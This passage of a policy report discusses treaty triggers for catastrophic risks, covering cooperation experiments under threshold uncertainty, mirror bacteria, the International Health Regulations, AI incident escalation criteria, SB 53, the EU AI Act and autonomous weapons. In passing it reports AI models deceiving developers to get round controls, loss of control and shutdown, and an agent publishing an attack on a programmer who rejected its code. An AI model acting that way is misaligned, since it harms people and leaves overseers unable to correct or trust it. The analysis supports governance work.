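This is a serious objection to calculating p, but the rule only requires governments to judge whether p is above or below the bar. If the bar is 0.2 per cent and informed estimates run from 1 to 20 per cent, all of them are above it and the disagreement does not matter. If they run from 0.01 to 5 per cent, they fall on both sides of the bar and the formula cannot settle the case. Governments can then look for a cheaper or more effective treaty without waiting for the experts to agree, since halving C or doubling e halves the bar.

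The rule is least useful when the probability is tiny and the loss almost unlimited. If L is 100 million and e is 0.5, the threshold is one in 50 million, and nobody can tell such a probability from zero. Fat tails make the rule even harder to apply, because they leave L itself in doubt. In such cases the decision has to depend mainly on the minimum standard of evidence.

### Why an unknown threshold weakens cooperation

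The break-even rule describes what a single planner should do for everybody, but states decide separately, and each compares its own costs with its own share of the benefit. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asks when states will avoid a shared disaster. The answer depends largely on threshold uncertainty, or not knowing the point at which a danger becomes a catastrophe.

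If countries know exactly how far they must cut emissions to avoid disaster, each can see that falling short would cause it, even if the others do their share. They then only need to coordinate, and treaties work well for that. Barrett illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which six players have €40 each. Unless they pay in €120 between them, each has a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever is left. Under a treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one player withdraws, the other five do best to pay in only €84 between them, because the sixth can then do no better than pay the missing €36. The sixth would end up with €4 instead of €20, and so has no reason to withdraw.

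If nobody knows where the threshold is, no country's effort is decisive. Each extra cut makes the disaster slightly less likely, but the country that makes it bears all the cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by leaving the effort to others. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, because countries can still see whether their contribution is decisive. Whether the uncertainty has thin or fat tails also makes little difference in Barrett's model.

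In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that could not be spent. A student's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid 5 cents to each of the ten players, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. The students announced nonbinding targets and pledges, then all chose at the same time how many chips to buy.

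With a known threshold of 150 chips, most groups avoided the loss. They did about as well when the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed, even though full cooperation was still best for the group. Each player would have finished with €30 if the group had bought all 200 chips, compared with €16 if it had bought none.

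A second experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), was designed to find the point at which cooperation fails. It used the same game with 500 students and five ranges for the threshold. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the threshold could be any of ten values, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. With a range of twenty, it is worth only 75 cents. The chip is worth less than it costs when the range is wider than about 15.8, so in theory groups should succeed in the first two rows below and fail in the rest.

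| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. The theory predicted that players in the last three rows would buy no chips. They did buy some, but many stopped at the ten cheap ones. A little uncertainty was enough to make cooperation fail. It held up fairly well when players knew the threshold to within about 3 per cent, but failed when they knew it to within 7 per cent.

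Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that better science may not be enough. Warning signs can raise false alarms or miss real dangers, and they tend to arrive late. If the threshold remains uncertain, states need a treaty that penalizes those who stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with them. This is an argument for binding rules over declarations when the evidence is poor.

### Have other experiments found the same?

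Uncertainty about a threshold mostly makes groups worse at reaching it, but the effect is less uniform than the first results suggest. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues had 180 students play the €40 game in groups of six over ten rounds. If a group fell short, its players always lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Groups always reached a known threshold of €120. They did worse when any of 13 values from €0 to €240 was equally likely, and worse still when they did not know the odds. To create unknown odds, the researchers had one student distribute 52 balls among the possible thresholds without knowing why, then drew a ball at the end. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that some other experiments have found no significant extra harm from unknown odds.

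Selfishness does not explain all the damage in this game. When the threshold could be as high as €240, even a perfectly united group should have stopped contributing at about €100, because players who have given away most of their money have little left to protect. The groups paid in about €101 on average, so they were cooperating roughly as well as they could, even though they ran a high risk of disaster. The chip experiments are better evidence that cooperation breaks down, because full contributions were still best for those groups.

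Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the known-threshold and uncertain-threshold versions with new players in Australia. Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent paid in that much, compared with 30 per cent of those facing a range of $0 to $240. Other groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Of these, 40 per cent reached $120 when the new range was $84 to $156, and 70 per cent did when it was $108 to $132. But each condition had only ten groups, and the difference between 30 and 70 per cent was not statistically significant.

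A larger study, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, had more mixed results. It recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 200 tokens per group. When the average threshold was 100 tokens, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions. When the average was 150, three-quarters of a group's tokens, 64 per cent of groups contributed that much if they knew the threshold in advance, but only 28 per cent did if it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Certainty therefore helped at the higher threshold, but more than a third of the groups that had it still did not contribute enough to avoid disaster.

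Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2017), in *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, found that groups facing an uncertain threshold often agreed on the best total contribution when they held a non-binding, unanimous vote on all members' contributions together. Negotiating rules can evidently reduce some of the harm that uncertainty does to cooperation.

### Can students stand in for states?

Economic games only partly model collective climate action. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action*, reviewed 165 studies and found that 92 had used only students. Just 21 had recruited from groups with a direct interest, such as climate policy-makers or people in affected communities. The review also lists seven ways in which the games differ from real policy. In most of the games, for example, players start with no history and cooperate by giving money, while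 real climate policy often requires people to stop doing something profitable.

Some evidence suggests that leaders behave much like everyone else. Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. However, small samples can hide real differences, and a minister also has to answer to people at home. İriş and Lee had teams elect delegates to play a threshold game for them. Under mild public pressure, the delegates contributed less because they gave more weight to whichever teammate had suggested the smaller amount.

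The general result probably applies to states too, since it follows from incentives they share with the students, but the exact dividing line does not, because it depends on the price of a poker chip. States can also do things the students could not, such as restrict trade with a country that refuses to join.

The game describes emissions well, since millions of small contributions add up to an unknown limit. It fits many technology treaties less well because they forbid an act, and states can know exactly which act even if they disagree about how bad the consequences would be.

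### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life have a handedness. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of many such molecules, and some show promise as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a living cell made entirely of mirror-image molecules. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium.

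In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had once hoped to create such organisms, but changed their minds after studying the danger. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, they wanted nobody to create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be exceptionally dangerous. They asked funders not to support attempts, but wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. Their position puts the burden of proof on the innovator, as the strong precautionary principle does, but only for the creation of mirror organisms.

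Scientists disagree about how soon mirror bacteria could be made and how dangerous they would be. The 2024 group thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away, while RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* gives a range of 10 to 30 years. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have pointed out that its structure might help it evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells. Ting Zhu, a leading maker of mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a living mirror cell was still a very distant prospect and that fear of it should not stop work on the molecules.

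On the joint reading, the case for a treaty fails now and would succeed only after a disaster had begun:

| Criterion | December 2026 | After a mirror bacterium has escaped and spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly probable | No agreed estimate | Yes |
| Tangible | A mechanism inferred from known biology | Yes |
| Immediate | No, probably a decade or more away | Yes |
| Irreversible | Very likely, if it can survive in the wild | Yes |
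| Catastrophic | Possibly | Increasingly clear |

RAND's *Mirror Life* similarly argues that the usual approach of watching a technology and managing harms as they appear does not apply to mirror life. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of RAND's July 2026 strategy, adds that there are few reliable early warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

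The trade-off reading gives a different answer, as some invented but cautious figures show. Suppose that a ban on creating mirror organisms would cost the world $10 billion and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If each life is valued at only $1 million, the loss would be $100 trillion. A ban that removed just a tenth of the risk would then be worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.1 per cent.

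The probability has several parts. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will make a mirror bacterium if there is no treaty, and a 50 per cent chance that it will then escape. That makes the chance of an escape 10 per cent, so the ban is worthwhile if an escaped mirror bacterium has more than a 1 per cent chance of killing on that scale. Somebody fairly sceptical about the biology could still put the chance above 1 per cent and support the ban, but on these figures somebody who puts it at one in a thousand should not.

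A wider ban that also covered useful mirror molecules would be harder to justify. If it cost $200 billion, the bar would rise to 2 per cent. Even if it were three times as effective, the bar would be about 0.7 per cent, well above the figure for the narrow ban. The difficult cases fall between the two bans, especially the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins for medicine but would also be a direct step towards a living mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established mechanism for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

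Barrett's theory gives some reason for optimism about mirror bacteria. States are uncertain how bad the bacteria would be, but they know which act to avoid, which is making the first one. In the experiments, uncertainty about the size of a loss hardly reduced cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because every player knew there would be some loss, while a government may believe there would be none, or that it could control the organism and use it as a weapon. If states tried to limit the research leading up to a mirror cell, they would again face a threshold nobody can locate.

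Scientists have so far done more about mirror life than governments have. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that its consequences could be catastrophic, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss it, kz24.news reports. RAND's strategy calls for the United States to start with transparent scientific cooperation with China. But *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found in July that governments had not yet set out policy responses. RBC-Ukraine has since reported that US government documents mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing restrictions. It also reports that a ban was meant to be on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in September, and that the two countries could still reach an agreement.

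If the earliest estimate is right, somebody could make a mirror bacterium in 2034. The mercury convention took seven years to go from first talks to legal force. If a treaty on mirror bacteria took as long, negotiations would have to begin in 2027 for it to be in force by 2034.

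## Triggers agreed in advance

Governments that cannot agree whether a danger already justifies a treaty may still agree on what would justify one. They can write that condition into an agreement as a trigger, with a duty that begins once someone finds that it has been met. Agreeing in advance is often easier than judging each danger as it appears, because nobody yet knows which country or company will bear the burden. But the agreement has to specify what to measure, who decides whether the condition is met, and what must happen next.

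### The International Health Regulations

The best working model is the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. WHO's member states adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, and amended it in 2024. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the full text.

A state must notify WHO of a single case of any of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. Nobody has to judge how serious the case is. For other events that might matter internationally, including outbreaks of cholera or Ebola, officials work through four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

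1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. It should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and it then has 24 hours to notify WHO. This can apply even if nobody has died, because the guidance allows an event to count as serious when there are few or no human cases.

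Requiring two properties out of four is a compromise between the "or" and "and" versions of Thierer's test. If each property occurs in one event in ten, independently of the others, then out of 10,000 events, 3,439 would have at least one property, 523 would have at least two, and one would have all four.

WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected state and a committee of experts. The Director-General can declare an emergency even if the state disagrees. The declaration leads to non-binding temporary recommendations, for example on screening travellers, which lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The regulations therefore require governments to report such events but leave them largely free to decide how to respond.

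The 2024 amendments added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency". An infectious disease qualifies if it needs rapid international action and is spreading widely in several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. A high risk is enough to meet any of the last three conditions, so the Director-General can act on a forecast.

The regulations attach hardly any extra duties to this tier, but the unfinished Pandemic Agreement would do more. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their output of relevant vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

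### How the alarm worked in 2020

On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice from the Wuhan health authorities about cases of unexplained pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January, although the regulations require a first response within 24 hours. Covid-19 was new, so it was not on the list of diseases that countries must always notify to WHO. But a cluster of unexplained pneumonia was unusual and potentially serious, so it met two of the criteria for notification.

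The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January, when fewer than 100 cases were known outside China. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the declaration could have come about a week earlier. It was more critical of what governments did next, and called February a lost month. Many countries took strong measures only after 11 March, when the Director-General described the outbreak as a pandemic.

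Think Global Health notes that the regulations did not define "pandemic" when Covid-19 emerged, and that WHO and its member states were slow to respond. The new tier addresses this problem, and Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. These changes will help if governments were waiting for a stronger warning in February 2020, but much less if they chose to wait despite the first one.

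### Eight questions about an AI incident

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, proposed a similar procedure for AI. It has three possible outcomes. Officials can escalate an incident, which mobilises an international response. They can issue an alert, which passes on information or offers help, or they can discard the incident as needing no international action. The procedure goes through eight criteria in order:

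| Criterion | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Was AI a causal factor? | Continue | Discard |
| 2. Is the AI system in scope? | Continue | Discard |
| 3. Has an immediate trigger been met? | Escalate | Continue |
| 4. Is the incident part of a broader pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Assess it alone |
| 5. Has it done severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind? | Escalate | Continue |
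| 6. Is international coordination needed to deal with its spread across borders? | Escalate, or sometimes alert | Continue |
| 7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a serious weakness that other systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

The third criterion is the equivalent of the always-notify list. Any of three events leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

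- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The weights of a dangerous model have leaked or been stolen, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards.
- The developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.

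*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) explains that the time to intervene is short in these cases and that nobody can see the whole chain of events. For example, a company may discover that somebody has copied its model, but it cannot see a stranger use the copy to make a nerve agent in another country. If the company has to wait for confirmed harm before it reports the theft, the report will come after the attack.

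For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues divide irreversibility into four layers. They illustrate the layers with the Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence. The sites flood the internet with propaganda so that AI companies will train their models on it. An audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 per cent of the time.

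| Layer | Question | Time needed to judge | The Pravda network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Can anyone stop the process that is doing the harm? | Hours | Partly, since companies can block known sites but new ones appear |
| Control | Can those responsible direct or shut down the system again? | Days to weeks | No, since nobody controls all the affected models |
| Technical state | Can they restore the models and data? | Weeks to months | Only by retraining models across the industry |
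| Society | Can trust and institutions recover? | Possibly years | No clear way back |

Each layer gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (completely irreversible). Officials rarely know the true score at first, so they start with the highest score the evidence allows and revise it later. Gomez and colleagues base this on option value, because lowering the score too early could permanently rule out some responses. This is reasonable when the score triggers an international phone call, since officials can stand down the next day. It would be much harder to defend if the same score could halt a technology, because the social effects of almost any new kind of incident will be uncertain for years.

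### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents:

| Outcome | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Escalate (5) | Espionage by state-backed hackers using Anthropic's coding tool; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the Pravda network |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code |
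| Discard (3) | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; Israeli military targeting systems; a school shooting in Canada by a man or woman whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged but not reported |

The ricin plot did not meet the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The accused was a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology. If investigators had found that an AI system gave expert-level help, the case would have escalated at once under the third criterion, even though the police stopped the plot before anyone was hurt.

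Discarding the case seems too hasty. The procedure's instructions are to keep an incident provisionally and look for more evidence when AI's role is unclear. Gomez and colleagues ask whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. Such cases probably do, since the police and an AI company would have the suspect's chat history, and neither is likely to share it quickly.

The result for the Israeli targeting systems is also odd. The testers discarded this incident because it was military, although it was potentially the most severe of the ten and the second criterion as written excludes no field of use. They suggest referring such cases to another body, or at least recording them.

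The procedure worked least well for harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. This harm has no starting date and crosses borders by default, so it would stay escalated forever. Gomez and colleagues instead propose using a sudden rise above an agreed baseline as the trigger, much as financial regulators watch for unusual losses from fraud, but nobody has agreed on a baseline.

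The severity scale helped little with this case or the deepfakes because its upper levels describe tangible outcomes. In one passage of the paper, the deepfakes count as severe when taken together, but in another they never reached that level and escalated only because they had spread across borders.

The test is useful for finding such gaps, but it cannot show that the procedure gives the right answers. The people who designed it also chose the incidents and applied the criteria, and there was no independent judgement to compare with theirs. The Pravda network is part of the Russian influence campaign, so the five escalations include some events twice.

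### What the EU and California leave out

Existing laws mostly trigger action only after damage occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*).

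Developers do not have to report every such risk as an incident. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Incident | Harm required before a report |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that has materialised | Actual harm from that risk |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
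| A model that deceives its developer to get round controls | None, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

An injury to one person is enough to meet the first and third rows, so the law is less restrictive than the figure of 50 suggests. But if thieves copy a dangerous model and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Only the last row can trigger a report before any harm occurs.

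The single-incident rule creates another gap. Suppose the same fault in a model contributes to three accidents that each kill 30 people. Ninety people have died, but no single accident has passed the threshold of 50. Unless the accidents involved stolen weights or a loss of control, they might never count as critical safety incidents.

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Its *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a similar duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

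The EU definition still applies only after something has gone wrong, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. An engineer cannot easily tell from a server log whether a model has breached a fundamental right. Providers must look for patterns after a product is on sale, but the Act sets no threshold at which many small harms together become a serious incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes a little further, because companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

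A wider trigger would also cover events that cause no harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require each developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why it is safe enough. The developer would then have 24 hours to tell the government about any event that weakened a claim in the case. If the case relied on the model's refusal to help with nerve agents, for instance, a reliable way around the refusal would be an incident, even if only a researcher had used it. However, a developer that claimed very little would have very little to report, so the government would have to reject vague cases at the start.

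### Triggers for a pause

Reporting rules tell governments about a danger. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also oblige them to act on it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed it after reviewing earlier plans. It has two stages:

1. States set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Above it, a developer must submit to audits of the model, its own security and its management of risk.
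2. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, examines the results. If it finds that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must ensure that its development is paused.

The institutes would set and revise the threshold. Earlier proposals had put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous, and such uncertainty about a threshold made groups fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. An agreed number would at least give states a limit they can all see. But since crossing it may do no harm in itself, they would need a penalty to deter states from doing so.

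The second stage relies on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own view that such tests cannot certify a model as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help with a bioweapon, but that one that can may not be either. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a weapon with AI help.

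The treaty's wording also leaves the burden of proof unclear. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The next requires states to pause development if the institutes determine that it does. When the tests are inconclusive, which will be often, the developer would have to stop under the first rule but could continue under the second.

Companies have adopted similar rules for themselves, known as if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it delays its work if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its weights would have to be secure against theft. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to a new model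 because it could not rule out that the model had reached such a threshold.

These commitments are voluntary, and the company that makes them can change them and usually judges for itself whether it has met the condition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company that expects its rivals to cheat has a good reason to want such a clause, but if every company has one, the first to drop its safeguards can free the others to relax theirs.

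States could remove that incentive by making the same rules binding on everyone. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that company policies of this kind closely match prevention and warning, the first two phases of the emergency system that China is extending to AI. If so, American companies and Chinese officials already work with similar ideas, and treaty negotiators would not have to invent them.

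The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence set much looser conditions in its final report of September 2024. It did not recommend an international AI agency then, but it thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. The report did not specify how to measure either condition or who should decide whether it had been met, so a government that opposes such an institution can always claim that the conditions have not been met.

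| Proposal or rule | What people measure | Who decides | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health regulations | Listed diseases; four questions | The state, then WHO's Director-General | Notification, then advice |
| Gomez and colleagues | Eight criteria | Left open | An international response or an alert |
| SB 53 | Four kinds of incident | The developer, at first | A report to the state government |
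| EU AI Act | Serious harm or a breach of rights | The provider, at first | A report to regulators, who can investigate |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Computing power, then audits | AI safety institutes | States pause development |
| If-then commitments | Dangerous abilities | The company | Stronger protections or a delay |
| UN advisory body | Seriousness and concentration of risk | Not specified | States consider a new institution |

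### Gaming, ageing and neglect

Even a trigger that is easy to measure can fail if a country reports bad numbers, as Greece did under the EU's limit on budget deficits. A deficit above 3 per cent of national output is supposed to start a procedure that can end in fines for countries that use the euro. In 2009, a new Greek government revealed that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 per cent, more than three times the earlier official figure, which had been close to the limit.

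AI developers would have similar opportunities to game the triggers. A company could stop training just below a computing threshold and improve the model by other means, or test it in a way that doesn't reveal its full abilities. Gomez and colleagues would count incidents with a shared cause as a cluster only if they occur within 30 to 90 days of each other, so a patient attacker could space them further apart. Using several measures and giving outside testers full access would make gaming harder but wouldn't prevent it.

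A numerical threshold can also become outdated. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model's performance four years later with about one-eightieth of the computing power. A threshold that covered every dangerous model when negotiations began could miss many by the time the treaty took effect. Scholefield and colleagues note that some earlier proposals called for a review every year and others every couple of months, which is far too often for a normal treaty amendment.

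States have found ways to update rules faster. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without ratifying the change. Amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every party that does not reject them by a deadline. This allowed the 2024 amendments to take effect in under 16 months, compared with eight years for the amendment to the Kyoto Protocol. However, states can opt out of amendments to the health regulations, as the United States did in July 2025.

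The most serious objection is that governments can ignore a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. In November 2003, after France and Germany had both broken the 3 per cent deficit limit, the EU's finance ministers voted to suspend the procedure against them. Several of those ministers could expect their own countries to face it. Since a reform in 2011, proposed penalties take effect unless a large majority of governments votes against them. But in 2016, when Spain and Portugal were due for fines, the EU set the amount at zero.

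An automatic penalty therefore helps only if governments are willing to let it take effect. They are more likely to tolerate a modest one, such as an inspection or a 60-day delay, than a permanent ban. Governments also need to be able to report honestly without suffering for it. In November 2021 South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. The next government to find a new variant might reasonably hesitate to report it.

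Chatham House (2026) argues, as Chesterman does, that lasting regimes usually follow a crisis. This casts doubt on agreeing triggers in advance, but it is partly a reason to prepare early. Chatham House also recommends preparing tools for particular emergencies, because states would take too long to improvise them in an AI crisis. The nuclear agency's guidelines served this purpose after Chernobyl. Using such tools would still depend on political will, but a trigger that no government will accept today could be ready if governments change their minds.

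### Who judges

Whoever decides whether a trigger has been met must be independent enough to give an unwelcome answer. WHO's Director-General has some independence, and in July 2022 declared an emergency over mpox although most of the expert committee opposed it. But WHO still depends on governments for money and for much of its information. AI safety institutes are less independent, because each is part of a government that may rely on the companies the institute tests. An international network of institutes would reduce that conflict of interest but not remove it, particularly if only the American and Chinese institutes had access to the most advanced models.

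Reliable judgement also needs a steady supply of evidence. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) points out that red lines can set thresholds in theory, while incident monitoring provides the evidence to refine and enforce them. AI companies currently hold most of that evidence and have the least reason to report it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could become a more neutral source. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, partly on the advice of the High-level Advisory Body, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual assessment of the evidence. The panel cannot inspect a company, declare an emergency or prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

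The panel could still give governments a finding on AI that none of them had written, as the Ozone Trends Panel did on CFCs. For the finding to act as a trigger, states would first have to agree which conclusion counts and what they will do if the panel reaches it. They could do this without giving the panel any new powers, just as a loan contract can tie its interest rate to a figure published by a central bank that is not a party to it.

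## Four uses of AI judged by the criteria

No trigger now in force obliges states to negotiate a treaty on AI, so governments must judge each dangerous use on the available evidence. In 2023 Chatham House noted that hard evidence for the gravest AI dangers was lacking. The evidence is much better now, but it is stronger for some uses than for others. Hackers have used AI in real attacks, and armies have begun to use weapons that can choose their own targets. The case for action on biological weapons still rests mainly on tests, and the case for action on superintelligence rests mainly on theory and trends.

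### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Once someone has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the operator may not know which target it will strike, when, or where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense. Autonomy does not require AI, since for over 40 years some warships have carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

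Countries are already using lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), although they are not yet widespread. Nobody can say how many people the weapons have killed, because public information seldom shows how far a human took part in an attack. The harm is therefore tangible and immediate, but it isn't clear that autonomy makes it worse. The ICRC fears that commanders cannot predict or limit the weapons' effects well enough to protect civilians, but Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that the weapons have big advantages under the laws of war.

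These weapons fail Thierer's test mainly on scale. A faulty drone kills a few people, and a catastrophe would require mass attacks on civilians or a war that escalated at machine speed. But states banned blinding lasers, which were even less capable of causing a catastrophe.

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework treaty that contains the laser ban. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a formal group of government experts took over after three years of informal meetings. In 2023 the parties asked this group to agree on the elements of an "instrument", without saying whether it would be binding. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair explains that it met for 30 days over three years and adopted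 its text by consensus in September 2026.

The text describes the weapons, confirms that existing law applies to them and calls for control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. That requirement would have been much easier to apply than the general language around it. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) said that states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An army could claim to meet that standard by having a commander approve the whole mission the day before.

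The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

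All 128 parties to the convention have to agree, so any one of them can block a decision. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise. Other governments also stood in the way of a treaty. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was among the states willing to support a new protocol. Most of the delay came from governments that did not want a binding rule, though Brazil's ambassador is also right that "diplomats are very slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

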